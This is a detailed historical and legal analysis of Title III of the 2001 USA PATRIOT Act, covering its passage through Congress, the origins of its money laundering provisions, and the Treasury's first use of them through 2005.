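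Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, had more success with an amendment on pooled, or "concentration," accounts. Citibank had moved Raul Salinas's money through such accounts. Her amendment would have let the Treasury require banks to tell investigators who was using the accounts. Gramm objected that people often used them for legitimate reasons, and the committee reduced what banks would have to report.

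The committee adopted Bayh's amendment on hawala dealers, which required them to report suspicious activity, as banks did, and required the Treasury to inspect registered dealers on site. Three weeks after the attacks, the committee would readily regulate informal money dealers, but it would not shut out friendly countries and was still willing to soften a rule about banks' own bookkeeping.

### One bill or two

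Leahy introduced the Senate's broad anti-terrorism bill, S. 1510, on the day of the committee vote. His co-sponsors included Sarbanes and the Senate leaders of both parties. The leaders skipped the usual committee stage for the bill as a whole. The Congressional Record (2001) shows that the Senate took it up on 11 October, allowing four hours for general debate and another 40 minutes for each of four amendments by Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat. One of these would have kept existing limits on police access to personal records, including financial ones. Levin supported it, but it failed. The Senate then passed S. 1510, including the money laundering measures.

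The House handled the two subjects separately, which is why the chronology has so many bill numbers.

| Date in 2001 | Action | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Senate Banking Committee approves its money laundering bill | 21–0 |
| 11 October | House Financial Services Committee approves H.R. 3004, the Oxley–LaFalce money laundering bill | 62–1 |
| 11 October | Senate passes S. 1510, covering both terrorism and money laundering | 96–1 |
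| 12 October | House passes H.R. 2975, its anti-terrorism bill, without strong money laundering measures | 337–79 |
| 17 October | House passes H.R. 3004 | 412–1 |
| 24 October | House passes H.R. 3162, which combines the two subjects | 357–66 |
| 25 October | Senate passes H.R. 3162 without changes | 98–1 |
| 26 October | Bush signs it | |

Press reports differ on vote counts and dates. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Poised to OK Money Laundering Bill* gives the House vote on H.R. 3004 as 412 to 1 but dates the first Senate vote to 12 October, one day after it took place. BenefitsPRO (2001), a trade publication, gives the House vote as 410 to 1.

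House leaders wanted to keep the money laundering bill separate from the anti-terrorism bill, and Oxley agreed. A credit union lobbyist told CU Times (2001) that nobody was sure why, but that the leaders might have feared slowing the main bill. Another credit union representative told BenefitsPRO that many lawmakers wanted to stop colleagues from adding unrelated "ornaments" to a high-priority measure. BenefitsPRO also reported word from the Senate that senators would not support an anti-terrorism bill without money laundering provisions.

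Leahy told the Senate on 25 October that the House had not asked for a conference, the usual negotiation between the two chambers. He said this was apparently an attempt by House Republican leaders and the administration to make the Senate accept the House version, which lacked strong provisions on money laundering and biological weapons. His account of their motives needs some caution, because he was one of the negotiators and was angry about how the House had behaved. A White House spokeswoman had said publicly around 11 October that Bush supported the Senate legislation. Both accounts could be true if the White House liked the money laundering measures but cared more about getting its surveillance powers quickly.

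The Senate had leverage because the administration badly wanted the surveillance powers. A leadership meeting late in the week of 15 October produced the outline of a deal. The House accepted the money laundering and biological weapons provisions. The administration failed to remove the expiry date on some of the new surveillance powers, and the Senate dropped its changes to a law on the conduct of federal prosecutors. House leaders then put the result into a new bill instead of holding the conference that Leahy said they had promised.

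Congress was considering the bills during an anthrax attack. In mid-October somebody opened an envelope in the office of Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, while 40 employees were there. Two preliminary tests indicated anthrax, and officials quarantined the office. BenefitsPRO reported that this could seriously delay the bills. Elise Bean, who was a lawyer on Levin's subcommittee staff, writes in *Combating Money Laundering* (2018) that the Senate clean-up took three months, covered seven buildings and cost $27 million. Yet the House passed H.R. 3004 in the same week that the envelope was opened. Leahy thought a final bill could have passed a week earlier, but he blamed the delay on the lack of a conference, not on the anthrax.

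### Banks and the remaining opponents

The American Bankers Association had been cool towards H.R. 3886. Its chief lobbyist, Edward Yingling, told the Wall Street Journal, "Obviously we've looked at our position with fresh eyes since Sept. 11" (*White House Seeks Powers To Prevent Money Laundering*, 2001). By 4 October the association supported "the thrust of the provisions" in both chambers' bills.

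The banking industry still wanted changes. In *Banking Industry Wants Changes* (2001), Yingling told The Herald-Sun that Congress should leave some of the details to the Treasury, and that the definition of a shell bank might cover legitimate banks on small islands. Levin accused some banks of paying "lip service" to tougher laws while working behind the scenes to derail them in the House. An unnamed congressional source said that Citibank wanted an exemption for any shell bank affiliated with a financial services company. The source thought the affiliation requirement would be useless as a safeguard, because a shell bank could set up a shell company and affiliate with that. In These Times' *Shell Game* quotes an anonymous staffer who gave much the same account and identified the lobbyist as the head of Citibank's anti-laundering department. Citigroup, Citibank's parent, replied that it was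 working with Congress to keep terrorists out of the banking system, without confirming or denying the story.

If Citibank asked for this, it did not get it. Levin explained the final text in a floor speech on 25 October, printed in the Congressional Record. A US bank could deal with a shell bank only if the shell belonged to the same group as a bank with a physical presence and the same regulator supervised both. The negotiators had also made the ban stricter than the House wanted by applying it to securities firms. Otherwise a bank could have moved its shell-bank clients to an affiliated broker. In the same negotiations, and perhaps in return, US firms got 60 days to close their existing shell-bank accounts.

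The industry seems to have done better on who would write the details. John Byrne of the American Bankers Association was pleased that bankers would have up to six months to comment on parts of the law while the Treasury wrote the rules. "We're fine," he told the *Los Angeles Times* shortly before the final votes. His group had assumed some legislation would pass after the attacks.

The remaining opponents were people who had opposed financial surveillance on principle. Bradley Jansen of the Free Congress Foundation, a conservative policy group, objected to making banks collect more information about customers. He also doubted that Congress could constitutionally let one official cut off a country or a foreign bank with so little guidance. Gramm had roughly the same objection, but he would have settled for a right of appeal, while Jansen wanted to remove the power. Paul Weyrich, of the same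 group, argued that the bill would burden banks without helping the government learn anything more about what terrorists were "thinking and doing".

Dick Armey of Texas, the House majority leader, was still trying to change H.R. 3004 on the day it reached the floor, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Critics Frantically Try to Weaken Bills Aimed at Money Laundering* (2001). He appealed to "the precious Bill of Rights that we are fighting to defend". He had also criticized international campaigns against tax havens as a disguised way of making small countries raise their taxes. Aides who favoured the bills suspected that Lindsey, the White House adviser, was also working against the legislation. Lindsey did not respond to the newspaper, and no other source confirms the suspicion.

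Ron Paul cast the only vote against H.R. 3004. He said the government would "waste time snooping through the financial records of innocent Americans". His argument had hardly changed since 1998. Of the three Republicans who had signed his dissent in 2000, Campbell had left Congress, and neither Barr nor Jones voted no. The House considered the bill under a procedure that limits debate, forbids amendments from the floor and requires a two-thirds majority, so opponents could not try to remove individual sections.

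The broader bill met more resistance. Sixty-six members of the House voted against H.R. 3162, and Feingold voted against both Senate versions. Most of the public argument was about wiretaps, searches and intelligence sharing. A member who disliked only the banking provisions could no longer vote against them without voting against the whole response to the attacks.

When Bush signed the bill on 26 October, the House Financial Services Committee's *President Signs Anti-Terrorist Financing Legislation* (2001) credited Oxley as the author of its money laundering legislation. On 25 October, Levin had told the Senate which provisions were his.

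### How much the attacks explain

The simplest explanation is that the attacks made the difference. Congress acted within 45 days, whereas Leahy recalled that it had taken nearly a year to agree on an anti-terrorism law after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that conservatives who might have fought the bills a year earlier did not want to be seen obstructing the fight against terrorism. Lobbyists and senators also said that 11 September had changed their positions. They had reason to say so even if it was untrue, but the senators' votes changed as well.

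The register of money transmitters is the clearest case. The same department, under the same Secretary, had postponed it in the summer and reversed itself within about two weeks of the attacks. Gurulé explicitly attributed the reversal to the attacks, and control of the Senate can't explain it.

The contents of the law also changed. Neither H.R. 3886 nor S. 1371 would have required every financial firm to verify the identity of its ordinary American customers. H.R. 3004 and the final law required this, only two and a half years after regulators had withdrawn the know-your-customer rule. The new duty was narrower than that rule, but it is hard to imagine Congress approving it in autumn 2001 without the attacks. The Senate committee also extended Levin's requirement for extra checks on foreign accounts from banks to other financial firms.

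There is nevertheless good evidence that the measures' prospects were already improving before 11 September. Gramm had lost his chairmanship in June, Sarbanes had scheduled a hearing for 12 September, and O'Neill and Ashcroft had changed their tone by August. At the September hearing, Chertoff described parts of the Justice Department's own proposals as very similar, if not identical, to Levin's bill. *How Sept. 11 Transformed Anti-Laundering Efforts*, an American Banker retrospective, says that lawmakers, chiefly Levin, had built the template for the financial provisions before the attacks.

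Some version of Levin's bill would probably have reached the Senate floor on its own, because Sarbanes had 11 Democrats on a committee of 21 and the bill had Republican sponsors.

But Republicans held 49 seats in the Senate, enough to block a bill by refusing to end debate. House leaders had not brought H.R. 3886 to a vote, and Armey and Lindsey might have opposed a new bill. The ban on shell banks and the new foreign corruption offences probably had the best chance of passing, because some large banks already refused shell banks as clients and the Treasury already supported creating the offences. The special measures had less support, and a general duty to identify customers had almost none.

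The change in the Senate also mattered after the attacks, because the Senate insisted on including the money laundering provisions. A Banking Committee under Gramm might well have produced a bill, but it would probably have been narrower and taken longer. H.R. 3004 would probably still have become law in some form after a vote of 412 to 1, but Armey, Lindsey and the banks would have had more time to weaken it as a separate bill. Oxley had originally hoped only to finish before Congress adjourned for the year.

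The attacks therefore explain the law's speed and much of its breadth, while the earlier shift helps explain why a detailed text was ready and why the Senate fought for it. It is impossible to know whether a smaller law would have passed in 2002 without the attacks. The hearing planned for 12 September would have been the first real test of what Gramm and the banks would accept from a Democratic chairman, but Sarbanes held it after the attacks, so it could not show what they would otherwise have accepted.

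## What the law required and where each part came from

Title III merged two texts from October 2001: the House's H.R. 3004 and the money laundering part of the Senate's S. 1510. Much of their content was older. These are the earliest forerunners of its ten main working provisions in the bills and rules since 1998:

| Section | What it does | Earliest forerunner |
|---|---|---|
| 311 | Lets the Treasury restrict dealings with a foreign bank, a country, or a type of transaction or account | H.R. 3886 (2000) |
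| 312 | Requires extra checks on foreign banks and rich foreign clients | S. 1371 (August 2001) |
| 313 | Bans US accounts for shell banks | S. 1371 |
| 314 | Lets the government and financial firms share the names of suspects | Senate draft (October 2001) |
| 319 | Lets the government reach the money and records of foreign banks that have US accounts | S. 1371 |
| 326 | Makes firms verify the identity of new customers | H.R. 3004 (October 2001), overlapping with the first step of the withdrawn 1998 rule |
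| 352 | Makes every financial firm run a compliance program | October 2001 drafts, following a 1987 rule for banks |
| 356 | Makes brokers report suspicious activity | October 2001 drafts, though the Treasury had already planned such a rule |
| 358 | Opens financial reports to intelligence agencies | October 2001 drafts; no earlier forerunner found |
| 359 | Puts informal money dealers under the Bank Secrecy Act | October 2001 drafts, building on the 1994 law on money transmitters |

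The four provisions aimed at foreign banks and their clients (sections 311, 312, 313 and 319) come from bills that members of Congress introduced before the attacks. The other six first appeared in a bill in October 2001, and they affect far more people, including anyone who opens a bank account in the United States.

The text that the U.S. Congress enacted shows signs of hurried assembly. Section 325 refers to "section 202 of this title", but Title III has no section 202. Section 319 cites a definition by the letter it had in the U.S. Senate's October draft, the *Uniting and Strengthening America Act* (2001), but the enacted text gives that definition a different letter.

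### Section 311: special measures

Section 311 gave the Treasury the five special measures from H.R. 3886, which range from keeping records to closing accounts. A case runs as follows:

1. The Treasury Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, and finds reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign country, a foreign bank, a type of transaction or a type of account is a "primary money laundering concern". The Secretary does not have to prove a crime.
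2. The Secretary chooses one or more measures, after consulting the financial regulators and weighing the cost to US firms.
3. The Secretary can impose any of the first four measures immediately by order, but must publish a proposed rule at the same time. The order lapses after 120 days unless the Treasury has issued a final rule by then.
4. To close accounts or put conditions on them, which is the fifth measure, the Secretary needs a regulation from the start.
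5. The Secretary notifies the House and Senate banking committees within ten days of acting.

Suppose the Treasury made such a finding about the Caribbean bank in the earlier example, which paid a Miami boat dealer on behalf of Delmar Trading. Under the first measure, the New York bank might have to report every transfer it made for the Caribbean bank. Under the fourth, it would have to identify Delmar and collect roughly the information it would want from an American customer. Under the fifth, it might have to close the Caribbean bank's account.

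Most of this wording matches the bill that the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services approved in 2000. The changes are mostly about procedure:

| Clause | H.R. 3886, section 101 | Title III, section 311 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | Foreign countries, foreign banks, types of transaction | The same, plus types of account |
| Standard for a finding | Reasonable grounds | Unchanged |
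| Officials to consult before a finding | Secretaries of State and Commerce, Attorney General, Trade Representative | Secretary of State and Attorney General only |
| Officials to consult before choosing a measure | Chairman of the Federal Reserve | The same, plus the Secretary of State and the other banking, securities, futures and credit union regulators |
| Effects to weigh | Action by other countries, cost to US firms, harm to payments and legitimate business | The same, plus timing, national security and foreign policy |
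| Evidence about a country | Includes tax advantages and a reputation as a tax haven | No mention of tax; adds evidence of business by terrorists or organised criminals |
| Information on a foreign bank's customers | "The same" as for the US bank's own customers | "Substantially comparable" |
| Form of the measures | Any of the five by order or regulation | First four by order or regulation, fifth by regulation only |
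| Time limit on orders | None | 120 days without a final rule |
| Meaning of "beneficial owner" | Treasury may define it | Treasury must define it, leaving out people with an immaterial interest |
| Notice to Congress | Within ten days | Unchanged |

The Senate's October draft already contained the 120-day limit and the regulation-only rule, so somebody added them within about two weeks of the hearing where Phil Gramm complained about the Secretary's power to act alone. Section 311 relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which agencies take comments on proposed rules and courts can review final ones. It did not create the special appeal or the procedure for secret evidence that Gramm had suggested.

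Under the new procedure, the Treasury can impose the first four measures before banks can object, as Paul Sarbanes had wanted. But it normally has to publish a proposal before imposing the fifth and strongest measure, which gives a foreign bank and its customers time to move their money.

The references to tax disappeared later. The U.S. Senate draft still counted "special tax" advantages against a country, but the final law does not. The drafters also dropped a clause from Levin's bill that would have made any fraud against a foreign government a basis for a laundering charge. That clause might have covered foreign tax evasion. These deletions would have answered complaints from Dick Armey and the dissenters of 2000 about pressure on low-tax countries, though no available record shows who asked for them.

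### Sections 312 and 313: foreign banks and private clients

Section 312 requires financial firms to have procedures for detecting money laundering through correspondent accounts for foreign banks and through private accounts of at least $1 million for foreign clients.

A US bank must apply stricter checks to a foreign bank that has an offshore licence, which forbids it to do business with citizens of the country that issued the licence or in that country's currency. The same applies if the licence comes from a country that the Treasury has singled out for special measures, or one that an international body, with the US representative's agreement, has listed as uncooperative. The US bank must then take reasonable steps to learn who owns the foreign bank (unless its shares trade publicly), watch the account more closely, and find out whether other foreign banks are using the account.

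For a private client, the US firm must take reasonable steps to identify the named and beneficial owners and find out where the money came from. If the client is a senior foreign political figure, or a relative or close associate of one, the firm must also look for signs of corruption. These rules would have applied to Raul Salinas and the sons of Sani Abacha.

The section comes from Levin's bill, S. 1371, the U.S. Senate's *Money Laundering Abatement Act* (2001), but it is weaker. The bill would have required enhanced checks, including ongoing monitoring, on every account of these two kinds. The final law requires them "where necessary", with set minimums for the riskier cases. The bill would also have barred US banks from holding any account for a foreigner unless a record in the United States named every owner, with an exception for the shareholders of publicly traded companies. Congress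 dropped that general rule. The nearest equivalent in the final law is the second special measure, which the Treasury can use only against targets it has named.

So if the Caribbean bank has an offshore licence, section 312 requires the New York bank to learn more about that bank, but not who its customers are or who owns Delmar Trading.

Section 313 forbids banks and securities brokers to hold correspondent accounts for shell banks, which are foreign banks with no physical presence in any country. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that other foreign banks aren't letting shell banks use their accounts, as a Jersey bank had done for Hanover Bank. To have a physical presence, a bank needs a fixed address in a country where it is authorized to do banking business. There it must employ at least one person full-time, keep its operating records, and be open to inspection by the authority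 that licensed it. A bank can rent an office and hire a clerk cheaply, so the inspection requirement probably matters most.

This section comes almost word for word from S. 1371, including the exception for shell banks affiliated with a real bank. Citibank therefore did not win that exception as a concession in October.

A firm that violates section 312 or 313, or ignores a special measure, faces a penalty of at least twice the amount of the transaction but no more than $1 million. These limits conflict for any transaction above $500,000, because the minimum penalty is then higher than the maximum. The previous maximum civil penalty was $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

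### Section 319: a foreign bank's money and records

The first half of section 319 lets the government reach money deposited at a foreign bank by seizing funds from that bank's account in the United States. Suppose a drug dealer deposits $2 million at the Caribbean bank, which keeps $30 million in its New York account. The law now treats the dealer's $2 million as if it were in the New York account, and the government can ask a court for an order to seize that amount there without tracing the dealer's dollars to New York. The Caribbean bank loses $2 million and has to recover it from the dealer.

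The dealer can contest the seizure in court, but the Caribbean bank generally can't unless the government accuses the bank itself of wrongdoing or the bank can show that it had already paid the dealer back. The Attorney General may drop a case if US law conflicts with the law of the foreign bank's country. That clause was in H.R. 3004, as printed in the Congressional Record (2001), but not in S. 1371. The House bill would have limited the seizure power to dollar accounts at foreign banks, but the final law has no such limit.

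The second half concerns records. Suppose that in 2002 the Attorney General wants the Caribbean bank's file on Delmar Trading.

1. A federal officer writes to the New York bank, which has seven days to give the names of the Caribbean bank's owners and of a person in the United States who can accept legal papers for it. The New York bank must keep both on file.
2. The Attorney General issues a subpoena. It can cover records that the Caribbean bank keeps at home, including records of how money came into the bank.
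3. The Caribbean bank can hand over the file or go to a US court to contest the subpoena. It does neither.
4. The Attorney General consults the Treasury Secretary and sends the New York bank a written notice, which arrives on Monday 3 June.
5. The New York bank has ten business days to end the relationship, so it must close the account by Monday 17 June.
6. If the bank waits until Thursday 27 June, it is ten days late and faces a penalty of up to $100,000, because the maximum is $10,000 a day. The Caribbean bank cannot sue it for closing the account.

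US courts have little power over a bank in the Caribbean, so the penalty falls on the bank in New York, which Congress can regulate but which has done nothing wrong until the deadline passes. At $10,000 a day, the penalty would total $3.65 million a year, which a very large bank could afford. Such a bank would probably worry more about its regulators, especially if it was planning a merger, because section 327 requires them to consider a bank's record against money laundering before they approve one.

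The Caribbean bank may be in a harder position, because its own country's secrecy laws could forbid it to release the file. It would then have to break those laws, lose the account or persuade a US court to excuse it. The clause on conflicting laws does not help here, because it applies only to seizures.

The duty to close the account and the daily penalty came from Levin's bill. H.R. 3004 had a subpoena power, but did not require the US bank to do anything if the foreign bank ignored a subpoena. The negotiators gave US banks ten business days to close an account instead of Levin's ten days, and 120 hours instead of 48 to answer a regulator's request for account records. But the subpoena power in the final law expressly covers records abroad, which the one in the August Senate bill did not.

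### Sections 326 and 352: did the 1998 rule come back?

The American Civil Liberties Union warned in 2000 that regulators might revive the know-your-customer rule. Sections 326 and 352 are the parts of Title III that most resemble that rule.

Section 326 told the Treasury and the other regulators to write rules on opening accounts. At a minimum, firms would have to:

- verify the identity of anyone opening an account, as far as is reasonable and practicable;
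- keep records of the information they used, such as the person's name and address;
- check the person's name against government lists of known or suspected terrorists.

The customer identification requirement comes almost unchanged from H.R. 3004. The table of contents of the Senate's October draft lists no equivalent, although the draft ordered a study of how to identify foreign customers. The final law also requires customers to comply once they receive adequate notice.

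Section 352 requires every financial institution to have a program against money laundering, with internal policies, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. Banks had needed these four things since 1987, so the section changed little for them and mainly affected other firms. The Bank Secrecy Act defines financial institutions broadly enough to include pawnbrokers, travel agencies and car dealers, but the Treasury could exempt businesses that its existing rules did not cover.

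The table compares the five duties in the 1998 proposal with what Title III requires for an ordinary customer and for a foreigner with a private banking account of $1 million or more.

| Duty in the 1998 proposal | Ordinary customer (sections 326 and 352) | Rich foreign client (section 312) |
|---|---|---|
| Establish who the customer is | Yes, when opening an account | Yes, including the beneficial owner |
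| Find out where the money comes from | No | Yes |
| Work out which transactions are normal | No | Not expressly |
| Monitor the account for unusual activity | Not expressly | Procedures to detect laundering, with closer scrutiny of political figures |
| Report suspicious transactions | Already required of banks since 1996 | Already required of banks since 1996 |

On the text alone, Title III did not enact the 1998 rule for ordinary Americans. Section 326 contains the first of the rule's five duties, but in a narrower form, because the 1998 rule would also have made banks look for a beneficial owner behind the named customer. Neither section requires a bank to ask an ordinary customer where her money comes from or to build a profile of her spending. Title III came much closer to enacting the rule for rich foreigners.

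In other ways Title III went further than the 1998 rule. It added a check against terrorist lists and extended the requirements beyond banks to other firms. Covering other firms addressed the banks' 1999 complaint about losing customers to brokers.

The critics have a better argument about what the Treasury could require later. Section 352 requires "internal policies, procedures, and controls" without saying what they must contain, and it lets the Treasury set minimum standards for them. In 1998 the regulators had tried to base a monitoring duty on a general 1986 law, and Congress had objected. After October 2001 the Treasury could use a newer and broader power to require monitoring without another vote in Congress. Banks were also still subject to the 1996 reporting duty, which already implied some monitoring.

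### Sections 314, 356, 358 and 359: who shares and who reports

Before 2001, information mostly went from banks to the government. Section 314 required the Treasury to write rules encouraging investigators to give banks the names of people reasonably suspected, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. Congress let the Treasury decide how banks should search for those names. The rules could require each bank to appoint someone to receive the names and monitor those people's accounts. Banks may use the names only to identify and report terrorism or money laundering.

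The section also lets financial firms share suspicions with one another after giving notice to the Treasury. A firm that follows the rules is immune from lawsuits for sharing and does not have to tell the customer. An innocent person could therefore come under suspicion at several banks without finding out or having anyone to sue. In return for their help, the Treasury was to send banks a report at least twice a year on patterns in suspicious activity.

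Section 356 ordered the Treasury to make securities brokers file suspicious activity reports. It allowed but did not require a similar rule for futures firms. For mutual funds and other investment companies, Congress asked only for a study. The study also had to consider whether small private holding companies, with five or fewer owners, should have to reveal their beneficial owners when they opened accounts.

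Section 359 widened the definition of a financial institution to include anyone who runs an informal money transfer business outside the conventional financial system. A hawala dealer would have to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions, as other money transmitters did. The Senate committee's version had also required on-site inspections of registered dealers. The final section left these out and gave the Treasury a year to tell Congress whether it needed more legislation and whether dealers should report suspicious transactions below the existing threshold of $2,000.

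Section 358 added intelligence work against international terrorism to the Bank Secrecy Act's criminal, tax and regulatory purposes. It also requires the Treasury to give an intelligence agency information from financial reports if the agency's head requests it for a purpose consistent with the Act.

The section also weakened two privacy laws. It added terrorism investigations to those exempt from the normal notice procedure of the Right to Financial Privacy Act. It also required credit reporting companies to hand over everything in a person's file if an authorised agency certified in writing that it needed the information for terrorism work. A supervisor at the agency signs the certificate, no judge reviews it, and the company may not reveal the request. These changes also apply to records that predate the law. They closely match H.R. 3004, but neither H.R. 3886 nor S. 1371 had anything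 similar.

### The remaining sections

Several other sections came from Levin's bill, S. 1371. Section 315 made foreign bribery and theft of public funds a basis for US laundering charges. Section 317 let US courts hear laundering cases against foreign banks that hold US accounts. Section 325 covers Levin's rules on pooled "concentration" accounts, but it permits the Treasury to issue them ("may"), whereas his bill required it to ("shall").

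H.R. 3886 supplied section 351, which gives firms wider immunity when they report a customer and forbids them to tell the customer. The Treasury can order extra reports from a particular area, and section 353, from the same bill, lengthened those orders from 60 days to 180.

Section 371, which came from the House, made cash smuggling a crime. A person who hides more than $10,000 and carries it across the border to avoid reporting it can get five years in prison and lose the money. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Supreme Court had ruled in 1998 that the government could not take all of the $357,144 a traveller lawfully owned but failed to declare, because that was too harsh a penalty for a mere reporting offence. Making the smuggling itself a crime gave prosecutors a stronger argument for keeping the cash. Section 365 made ordinary businesses report cash payments above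 $10,000 to FinCEN. Section 361 established FinCEN by statute, which had not been done when the Treasury created it in 1990.

The negotiators left out some proposals. S. 1371 and H.R. 3004 would both have made it a specific crime to lie to a financial institution about a customer's identity. The 2000 bill would have put a privacy advocate on the Bank Secrecy Act's advisory group.

### What Congress left to the regulators

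The 45 days were enough to pass the law but not to settle what many firms had to do. Congress set the Treasury a series of deadlines, most of them within a year:

| Deadline | What was due |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2001 (60 days) | Ban on shell-bank accounts and the record duties of section 319 take effect |
| 31 December 2001 | Proposed rule on suspicious activity reports by brokers, with the final rule by 1 July 2002 |
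| 23 February 2002 (120 days) | Rules on sharing information |
| 24 April 2002 (180 days) | Rules on checking foreign accounts; compliance programs begin, with rules that take account of a firm's size and business |
| 23 July 2002 (270 days) | Checks on foreign accounts take effect |
| 26 July 2002 (nine months) | Secure network for filing reports to FinCEN |
| 26 October 2002 (one year) | Customer identification rules take effect |
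| 26 April 2004 (30 months) | Treasury review of the international provisions |

The Treasury had to write rules on who counts as a beneficial owner and what steps a bank must take to keep shell banks out of its accounts, but the law set no deadline for either. The law also let regulators decide which documents prove a customer's identity and which firms to exempt. Banks had asked for this flexibility, and it moved many of the remaining disputes from Congress, where the vote had been almost unanimous, to rule-making.

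Only some parts of Title III would start on time if the Treasury missed a deadline for issuing rules. Congress set the checks on foreign accounts to start after 270 days "whether or not final regulations are issued". The shell-bank ban and the compliance programs also had their own starting dates. Customer identification, the brokers' reports and the government's sharing of names with banks all depended on rules, so a late rule would delay them. The automatic dates protected at least part of Title III from the kind of delay that had held up the register of money transmitters.

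### The review clause

Section 303, headed "4-year congressional review", provided that from 1 October 2004, the first day of fiscal year 2005, Title III would end if Congress passed a joint resolution declaring that its provisions "shall no longer have the force of law". That date was less than three years after Bush signed the law.

Under the clause, Title III would continue unless its opponents won a vote to end it. This was a much weaker check than the expiry date on many of the new surveillance powers in Title II, which would lapse on 31 December 2005 unless Congress voted to keep them.

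Congress can repeal any law at any time, so section 303 added only a faster procedure for repealing Title III. The October draft before the U.S. Senate would have given a repeal resolution priority in both chambers. The final version keeps the special procedure in the Senate, but otherwise provides only that Congress "should" consider the resolution quickly. The president could also veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would require two-thirds of both chambers.

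## First use, 2002 to 2005, and whether the law fitted the attack

The Treasury missed two of the main deadlines Congress had set. Its rules on sharing suspects' names with banks were due in February 2002 and came out in September. The customer identification rules should have taken effect by 26 October 2002, but firms did not have to comply until 1 October 2003, almost two years after Bush signed the law.

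Other duties started on time but ran into practical trouble. US firms had until 26 December 2002 to collect information from the foreign banks that held accounts with them. Two days before the deadline, a notice in the Federal Register (2002) reported that many firms, mostly in the securities industry, needed more time. These firms had to explain an American law to foreign banks that might speak another language and work differently.

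### Checking who the customer is

The identification rule had to suit banks, brokers, mutual funds and futures firms, and the Treasury wrote it jointly with seven financial regulators, which it had never done before. The process took over a year and a half, according to GAO's *USA Patriot Act* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programs for Congress. Under the final version of May 2003, a firm opening an account had to:

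- collect identifying details, including an address, a date of birth and an identification number;
- verify enough of them to form a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was;
- keep the details for five years after the account closed;
- tell customers about the check;
- compare their names with any list of suspected terrorists that the Treasury designated for this purpose.

An American had to give a Social Security number and a foreigner had to give a government-issued photo ID, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Customer Identification Programs Mandated by the USA PATRIOT Act*. The firm could verify the details from documents such as a driver's license or by asking a credit reporting agency. How thoroughly it checked depended on the risk, which it had to judge for itself.

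The last duty had no practical effect at first, because in May 2005 the Treasury still had not designated a list. A separate, older requirement barred banks from dealing with anyone on the Treasury's blocking list. Some banks gave customers a different impression. *Liberty in the balance* (Stanton, 2003), a Sacramento Bee article, describes a homeowners' association near Las Vegas whose new bank wrote that the Patriot Act required it to look for "any terrorist links" among the people who could sign checks. The board members refused to send their details, started writing checks anyway and heard no more about it.

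The draft rule drew about 500 comments, a tiny fraction of the number on the know-your-customer proposal. The new rule was narrower, and Congress had already ordered it, so commenters could affect only the details. In July 2003 the Treasury asked whether banks should have to photocopy identity documents and whether they should refuse some foreign ones. It received more than 34,000 comments, mostly about the *matrícula consular*, an identity card that Mexican consulates issue to Mexicans living abroad. This dispute had little to do with financial privacy. The Treasury kept the rule unchanged because it thought any list of unacceptable documents would soon be out of date.

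Some regulators had trouble distinguishing the new rule from the one they had withdrawn in 1999. GAO reviewed 176 examinations of financial firms from the rule's first eight months and found six in which the examiner had confused it with other checks on customers. In 2004 the FDIC ordered two banks, BAC Florida Bank and Beach Bank, to correct violations of the identification rule. It faulted them for lacking an effective identification program "and/or" effective know-your-customer policies, although the rule did not require know-your-customer policies. This may have been careless drafting, since the duty to report suspicious activity already implied some knowledge of customers. But it slightly supports the ACLU's warning that regulators might bring back the old rule without a vote.

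Many businesses that Title III could have covered were not yet covered. The Treasury had indefinitely postponed the compliance program requirement for commodity trading advisers and the operators of commodity investment pools. FinCEN had proposed to cover travel agents, car sellers and people who handle real estate closings, but was still reviewing the idea in December 2003. "The statute goes out much further than it has gone yet," its chief counsel, Judith Starr, told Stanton. A Marriott vice president complained at an industry conference that the hotel chain now counted as a money services business because it cashed checks and changed currency, and wondered whether it had to look up the name of anyone who ordered a cocktail.

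### One name, 20,000 institutions

Section 314(a) let the government ask financial firms across the country whether they had done business with a particular person. FinCEN sent its first request on 4 November 2002. The system replaced a "Control List" that the FBI had used to tell banks about suspects, according to the FDIC's *Treasury Issues Moratorium on Section 314(a) Information Requests* (2002). FinCEN suspended the new system after three weeks. By then it had sent ten requests, and only the first had gone through the whole process, according to BankersOnline's *Status of the USA PATRIOT Act Section 314(a)/Information Requests*. Some banks did not know which accounts to search, and others did not know how to handle the requests at all.

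The system restarted on 18 February 2003 with the simpler procedure that FinCEN (2003) had announced earlier that month:

1. An investigator gives FinCEN a suspect's name, with any date of birth, Social Security number, address or alias.
2. FinCEN checks that the case involves terrorism or significant money laundering. It sends out the names in a batch every two weeks, to about 20,000 institutions.
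3. Each institution searches specified records once. It has two weeks to reply, instead of the original one.
4. If it finds the person, it reports only that it has a match and whom the investigator should contact.
5. The investigator needs a subpoena or other legal process to get the records themselves.

This was easy for investigators but much harder for some banks. An official at one midsize regional bank told the 9/11 Commission staff that he had to email 28 people to answer a single request. Other banks could search their records only by hand. Bankers also complained to GAO that they rarely heard whether their answers had been useful.

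The searches did find accounts. In one terrorism case, agents had found two accounts by conventional means, and section 314(a) turned up 19 more. An FBI official told GAO about a suspect with four known accounts who turned out to have others at 45 institutions in 23 states. FinCEN's *314(a) Results Greatly Enhance Case Involving Material Support to Terrorism* describes a third case, in which a request identified more than 200 accounts. By the time it was written, investigators had carried out 33 search warrants, issued over 400 grand jury subpoenas and arrested two people. One had been convicted of immigration violations, and the other faced charges of violating immigration and economic sanctions laws.

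The agencies supplied these examples and presumably chose good ones. They are strong evidence that the system could find accounts investigators would otherwise have missed, but weaker evidence that it caught terrorists. Justice Department officials valued the system but did not necessarily expect to prosecute more cases because of it.

### How the hijackers moved their money

The 9/11 Commission's staff published their study of terrorist financing in August 2004. The commissioners had not reviewed it, and their vice chairman, Lee Hamilton, said he had first seen it a few hours before he presented it to Congress (House Committee on Financial Services, *The 9/11 Commission Report*, hearing transcript, 2004).

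*The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, the 9/11 Commission's appendix to the study, estimates that the attacks cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000. About $300,000 of this went through the hijackers' accounts at US banks. The hijackers received roughly $130,000 by wire from the United Arab Emirates and Germany, brought in cash and traveler's checks, and used bank cards to draw on accounts abroad.

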